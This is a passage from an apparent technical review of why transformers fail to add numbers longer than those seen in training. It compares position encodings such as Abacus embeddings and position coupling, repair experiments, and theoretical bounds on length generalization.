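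A researcher can also train the later position vectors without using longer inputs. *A Frustratingly Easy Improvement for Position Embeddings via Random Padding* (2023) does this for question answering by moving short texts to later positions. This may not be enough for addition, since *Position Coupling* (2024) reports that training all the position vectors this way does not necessarily give better results on longer sums than using no position encoding. Success with long texts may not carry over to arithmetic either. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that researchers have studied the benefit of position interpolation much less for longer arithmetic.

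### Changing only the position parameters

With learned absolute embeddings, a researcher can train only the vectors for the new positions and freeze everything else. If this repairs the model, the procedure seems to have already worked, because the layers that add and carry are unchanged. Ordinary rotary encoding doesn't allow this test because it has no trained position vectors to adjust.

*Correlation-Aware Select and Merge Attention for Efficient Fine-Tuning and Context Length Extension* (2024) describes a partial substitute. Because rotary encoding acts only on queries and keys, the fine-tuning updated the weights that produce them, along with the token embeddings and normalization layers. The model could then find a hidden password in texts of up to 256,000 tokens. But queries and keys also match tokens by content, so the fine-tuning may have changed more than how the model uses position.

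Even a tighter restriction would not settle the question. Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, started with two-layer transformers whose weights were random and froze all the layers in between the input and the output. They then trained different parts of the rest to add 10-digit numbers written backwards:

| Parts trained | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Output layer | 27.3% |
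| Token vectors and output layer | 48.5% |
| Token and position vectors | 100% |
| Token vectors, position vectors and output layer | 100% |

The frozen layers had never trained on addition, but the network added perfectly when given suitable input vectors. Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network could already add once it had the right encoding. In that sense, almost any sufficiently wide transformer might contain an adding procedure, which is not what people mean when they say a failing model can add.

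They did not train position vectors alone, so their results do not show that a position-only repair can create addition. But a researcher who tries such a repair should also try it on a random network and on one trained for another task, such as copying numbers. If either of them also learns to add long numbers, the success of the original repair is weak evidence that the failing model already had the procedure. A position-only repair might also work in a model with a separate rule for each column, because the new vectors could make column 21 use the rule for column 20.

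### Comparing a model before and after training

Researchers can also look inside the model to see what the extra training changed. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) gave Llama-7B short descriptions of objects in seven boxes and asked what was in one of them. The model was right 66 percent of the time, while versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82 percent of the time.

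In the original model, 72 attention heads did this task as well as the whole model. Some passed on the position of the right object, and others used that position to fetch the object. In the fine-tuned models, the same heads did the same jobs and reached 72 to 73 percent accuracy on their own. The full circuits in those models had 175 heads, so training had strengthened the old mechanism but also added to it.

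They then copied activations from a fine-tuned model into the original while both read the same text. Replacing the output of the heads that fetch the object recovered the whole improvement, but this is weak evidence about the rest of the original model, because that output already contains the answer. Replacing the output of the heads that pass on the object's position also helped substantially. This is better evidence, because the original model still had to fetch the object.

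The same comparison would work for a model that fails at long addition. A researcher could repair a copy by training it on a few long sums, then move only the copy's position signals into the original model. If the original then added correctly in several new columns, its own layers would have done the adding. This patch would still need the same checks as any other.

### Speed, spread and parameters

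For a model that has trained on sums of up to 20 digits, a repair with a few 25-digit sums could have these results:

| Result | Explanation it favours | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The repair needs far fewer examples than training from scratch | Broken position index, weakly | The model may have combined old rules into a new procedure |
| The model adds digit pairs that the repair examples left out of the new columns | Broken position index | It may have begun to share its rules during the repair |
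| The repair spreads to 30 digits | General procedure after the repair | The procedure may be new |
| The repair works only at 25 digits | Neither | Both the positions and the rules for further columns may be missing |
| New position vectors are enough | Broken position index | They may create or select a rule |
| Only changes to other weights help | Missing algorithm, weakly | Those weights may also control lookup |

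The strongest evidence for a broken index would combine several of these results. A repair would be unlikely to have taught the network addition if it changed only the position vectors, used only short sums, worked at many new lengths and failed on a control network. With learned absolute embeddings, the repair would also have to train all the later positions using those short sums.

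## What does success with a different position encoding show?

Researchers can train a new model with a different position encoding instead of repairing the failing one. If the new model learns from the same short sums but can add much longer numbers, the old encoding seems to be the whole problem. McLeish and colleagues got this kind of result with an encoding designed for arithmetic, as did Cho, Cha and colleagues in *Position Coupling*.

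### The same label for matching digits

Both encodings give digits of equal place value the same label, and each label has its own trained vector. McLeish and colleagues, who call their encoding Abacus embeddings, write every number with the units digit first and count the labels up from the start of each number. Cho and colleagues keep the two numbers in ordinary order, reverse only the answer, and add zeros so that the answer always has one more digit than the numbers.

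The sum 4826 + 1357 = 6183 therefore becomes 6284+7531=3816 with Abacus embeddings and 4826+1357=38160 with position coupling. These are the labels if Abacus starts at 1 and position coupling at 6:

| Column | Digits in the two numbers and the answer | Abacus label | Coupling label | Ordinary positions in 4826+1357=38160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 6, 7, 3 | 1 | 9 | 4, 9, 11 |
| Tens | 2, 5, 8 | 2 | 8 | 3, 8, 12 |
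| Hundreds | 8, 3, 1 | 3 | 7 | 2, 7, 13 |
| Thousands | 4, 1, 6 | 4 | 6 | 1, 6, 14 |

Position coupling also gives the plus and equals signs the label 10 and gives the extra 0 at the end of the answer the label 5. After the equals sign, the model must use the digits labeled 9. After it writes the units digit, which also has the label 9, it must use the digits labeled 8. The label it must use is always one lower than the latest token's label, whether the numbers have four digits or 200.

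Index hints work similarly, but they are extra tokens that the model has to read and write. Abacus and position coupling add the label to each digit's vector, so the input stays the same length and the model writes only the answer.

### Training the higher labels

Both methods start the labels at a random number during training, so that short sums also train the vectors for higher columns.

McLeish and colleagues took this idea from *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2023), which proposed giving tokens random positions in increasing order, usually with gaps between them. For example, the ten tokens of "4826+1357=" might get the positions 3, 8, 9, 17, 24, 25, 31, 40, 46 and 58. This lets the model train on high position numbers even when its inputs are short. The tokens stay in order, but the distances between their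 positions vary from one input to the next, and the positions don't indicate which digits to add together.

### Results on longer sums

Cho and colleagues compared several methods on the same task, with zero-padding, reversed answers and training sums of up to 30 digits:

| Position signal | Longest sums with median accuracy above 95% |
|---|---|
| None (NoPE) | 34 digits |
| Ordinary positions with a random start | 34 digits |
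| Index hints and ordinary positions with a random start | 40 digits |
| Index hints without a position encoding | 45 digits |
| Position coupling | 200 digits, the longest tested |

The models with position coupling had one or three layers, and the others had six. Position coupling also did well when the training sums were shorter, with one-layer models trained on up to 10 digits handling 70 digits and those trained on up to 20 handling 135. McLeish and colleagues' result of up to 99 percent accuracy at 100 digits is an average of three runs.

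The poor result for NoPE contrasts with Kazemnejad and colleagues' finding, in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, that NoPE did best across ten tasks. A ranking averaged over many tasks is evidently a poor guide to addition, where the model has to line up two numbers.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also got from 5 digits to 50, but with a relative encoding and numbers padded to as many as 50 places. Their model also processes the whole sum at once and outputs all the digits in parallel, so it doesn't have to track which digit to write next.

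Accuracy declined gradually as the numbers grew and dropped sharply at 50 digits. The researchers attribute the drop to the padding, because a 50-digit number leaves no room for the padding that had always separated the numbers in training. In another version, they based the relative encoding on place value and put up to 20 random tokens before, between and after the numbers. The model did as well as it had without the random tokens.

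### Was the old encoding the only fault?

The success of the new encodings does not show that a model with the old encoding already had a working procedure for addition. The new encodings, like the corrected attention of Duan and colleagues, were used in new models, which may have learned to add in a different way.

A new position encoding can change which rules a model learns as well as making digits easier to find, and random labels make this quite likely. With ordinary positions in a fixed layout, the same position always marks the same column, so a model can fit its training sums with a separate rule for each column. With position coupling, the label 9 can mark the units in one training sum and the thousands in another, so any rule tied to that label has to work for both. If the new encoding prevents column-specific rules, the old model was missing the algorithm, even though the researchers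 changed only the encoding.

Leaving 7 + 8 out of the hundreds column during training would also help test this. If only the model with the new encoding then added 7 + 8 correctly in that column, the encoding would have changed the procedure as well as the lookup. If both models did, a broken index would more likely be why the old model fails on longer sums.

The labels come from a program outside the model that recognizes the numbers and matches their columns, so the model never has to line them up itself. For multiplication, Sabbaghi and colleagues needed a different encoding. It gives each digit of the shorter number one fixed vector, because that digit affects every part of the answer. After training on numbers of up to 5 digits multiplied by numbers of up to 3, the model kept 90 percent of its original accuracy when the longer number had 16 digits. In both tasks, the researchers built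 knowledge of the calculation into the position signal.

Even with these labels, some models fail. Cho and colleagues tried position coupling with different number formats and two sizes of model. These are the median accuracies on 200-digit sums:

| Format | One layer | Six layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-padding, answer reversed | 97.7% | 68.3% |
| Zero-padding, all numbers reversed | 96.7% | 92.2% |
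| Zero-padding, ordinary order | 5.6% | 58.2% |
| No padding, answer reversed | 0% | 94.5% |
| No padding, all numbers reversed | 0% | 13.8% |
| No padding, ordinary order | 0% | 57.6% |

Matching digits shared a label in all these experiments. The one-layer model's failure in ordinary order could come from carrying, since a single layer allows only one round of lookup. The effect of padding is more surprising, because both numbers in each test sum had the same length and padding only added a leading zero to some answers. Padding must have affected the results mainly by changing what the models learned in training.

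The six-layer model's lower score in the standard format cannot come from a lack of capacity. Cho and colleagues prove that one layer with two attention heads can add very long numbers with position coupling, and a deeper model can do the same calculation. They suspect that deeper models more easily learn shortcuts that work only at the trained lengths. The best six-layer runs were nearly perfect at 200 digits, so results varied between runs even with the same encoding.

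Changing the architecture can also reduce errors without changing the position labels. McLeish and colleagues raised average accuracy on sums longer than those in training from 92.9 to 99.1 percent by running the same layer repeatedly and feeding the original input back in each time. Repeated layers also helped models with FIRE or no position encoding. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on longer problems when the number of repetitions depends on the problem's difficulty. Repetition may make carrying easier to learn, but it also gives the model more chances to find the right digits, so these gains don't show what the remaining fault was.

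Sabbaghi and colleagues made the opposite comparison by keeping the absolute encoding and changing the training data. They added zeros to the right of short sums, turning 826 + 357 into 82600 + 35700, so that training covered digits at every position. The model got more than 99.9 percent of these shifted sums right but still failed on ordinary longer ones, so untrained positions cannot explain the failure. On 10-digit sums, most of its errors were in the units digit, although it could add single-digit numbers well. In training, every number with more than five digits had ended in zero, and the model seems to have learned this pattern.

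The successes also depended on longer sums because the researchers used them to choose among saved versions of each model. Cho and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on 200-digit sums, and Sabbaghi and colleagues also made their choice using longer sums. These sums did not change any weights, but they helped the researchers pick a version that generalized.

### Which tasks should generalize?

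The RASP-L conjecture of Zhou, Bradley and colleagues is an influential theoretical proposal about which tasks a transformer can learn from short examples. RASP is a programming language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, and RASP-L is a restricted version meant to contain only programs that transformers learn easily. A RASP-L program can compare two positions or move to the next or previous one, but it cannot do other arithmetic on positions, such as halving them.

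According to the conjecture, a transformer is likely to succeed on longer inputs if a single transformer could solve the task at every length with a simple RASP-L program. The training data must also be varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fits the data but fails on longer inputs. In one test, models were trained to count from one number to another. Those trained on sequences of up to 60 tokens were nearly perfect at 150, but those trained on a single length did not generalize at all.

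Ordinary addition does not meet these conditions, mainly because finding the middle of the input and the matching digits requires arithmetic on positions. Index hints remove that need. Zhou and colleagues also suggest, as a simplified model, that transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training data. If so, labeling the digits differently can change which program is shortest, and therefore what the model learns. A new model's success would then be weak evidence about the procedure the old model learned.

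Zhou and colleagues present the conjecture as a way to predict results and do not claim that trained weights resemble the program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) argues that a short program may not be enough to make a task easy to learn, because a large, randomly initialized transformer would probably mix many computations together at first.

Huang, Yang and colleagues prove a related result about an idealized learner in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. The learner is given the correct output for every input up to length n/2. Among the transformers that fit these outputs, it selects one that is close to the simplest by a particular measure. If an idealized transformer can solve the task at every length using only nearby positions and repeating position patterns, the selected transformer is correct up to length n once n is large enough.

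Addition is not one of these tasks. Suppose each half of the input is one of the two numbers to be added. Huang and colleagues prove that, in such a transformer, the second half can receive only about C log N bits of information from the first, where N is the length of each half and C is fixed. A random 100-digit number contains about 332 bits and a 200-digit number about 664, but doubling N adds only a fixed amount to C log N. For long enough numbers, the second half therefore cannot receive all the digits needed to compute the sum.

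The theory correctly predicted which models generalized in experiments on eight algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) also reports that tasks outside the guaranteed class tend to fail at longer lengths. But the theory covers only NoPE and absolute encodings with one position per token. Abacus and position coupling give several tokens the same position label, so their success does not contradict it. The lack of a guarantee also does not prove that a model trained on lengths up to n/2 will fail at length n.

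Huang and colleagues do not say how large n has to be. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) gives explicit bounds for transformers with no position encoding and limited numerical precision. If two such transformers give the same outputs on all inputs up to a certain length C, they also give the same outputs on all longer inputs. C depends on the size of the models, their precision and the number of different symbols.

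If the training inputs are random and have up to K symbols, the number of examples that guarantees a given accuracy is proportional to 1/a(K), where

a(K) = probability of at least C successes in K trials, each with probability 1/s

and s is the number of different symbols. With two symbols and C = 20, inputs of up to 20 symbols require about a million times the minimum number of examples. With inputs of up to 40 symbols, the factor is less than two. Below C there is no guarantee, however many examples the model sees, because two different procedures may agree on all of them.

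These bounds do not apply directly to addition in its usual layout, because the transformers in the proof have a fixed number of possible internal states and so cannot store a first number of unlimited length.

### The positional realizability score

In October 2026, Han and colleagues proposed a score that predicts, before anyone trains a transformer, whether a position encoding suits a task. They fit a single attention head that uses only position, so that it gives its highest score to the right token at a training length L₀. They then apply the same head to a longer input of length L and calculate

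α = new positions where the right token scores highest / new positions where the task has a right token

A tie counts as a failure. With rotary encoding, α is 1 for finding the previous token and 0 for copying, where the distance to the token being copied grows with the length of the input.

Han and colleagues tested 35 combinations of encoding and task on one-layer, one-head transformers. The score perfectly separated the six that generalized from the 29 that did not. It did no better than a simple rule, though, which says that relative encodings suit fixed distances and absolute encodings suit fixed positions. The researchers list five ways in which the score can fail:

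| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| A general solution exists, but the fit selects another | With sines and cosines, some head can find the previous token at any length, but the fitted head scores only 0.45 at 60 tokens |
| The tokens themselves identify the target | On a task of matching repeated tokens, the score is 0, but a two-layer ALiBi model reached an accuracy of 0.84 |
| More heads or layers provide another method | Two heads together can solve copying, which one position-only head cannot |
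| The score is too low for some slowly turning rotary encodings | A trained model generalized when the score predicted failure, for unknown reasons |
| The trained model selects a different solution from the fitted head | For finding the first token with rotary encoding, the score at 30 tokens was 0.80, but the trained models' accuracy was 0.13 |

A low score does not rule out success on longer inputs in the first four cases, and a high score does not guarantee it in the last. Neither the score nor the researchers' theorem on relative encodings covers addition.

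On addition, training can still fail to find a general solution that the model could have learned, as it did for many of the six-layer models with position coupling. The same may happen with a model that uses an ordinary encoding. If a new encoding succeeds where the old one failed, it may have made a general solution possible, or it may only have made training more likely to find one that was already possible.
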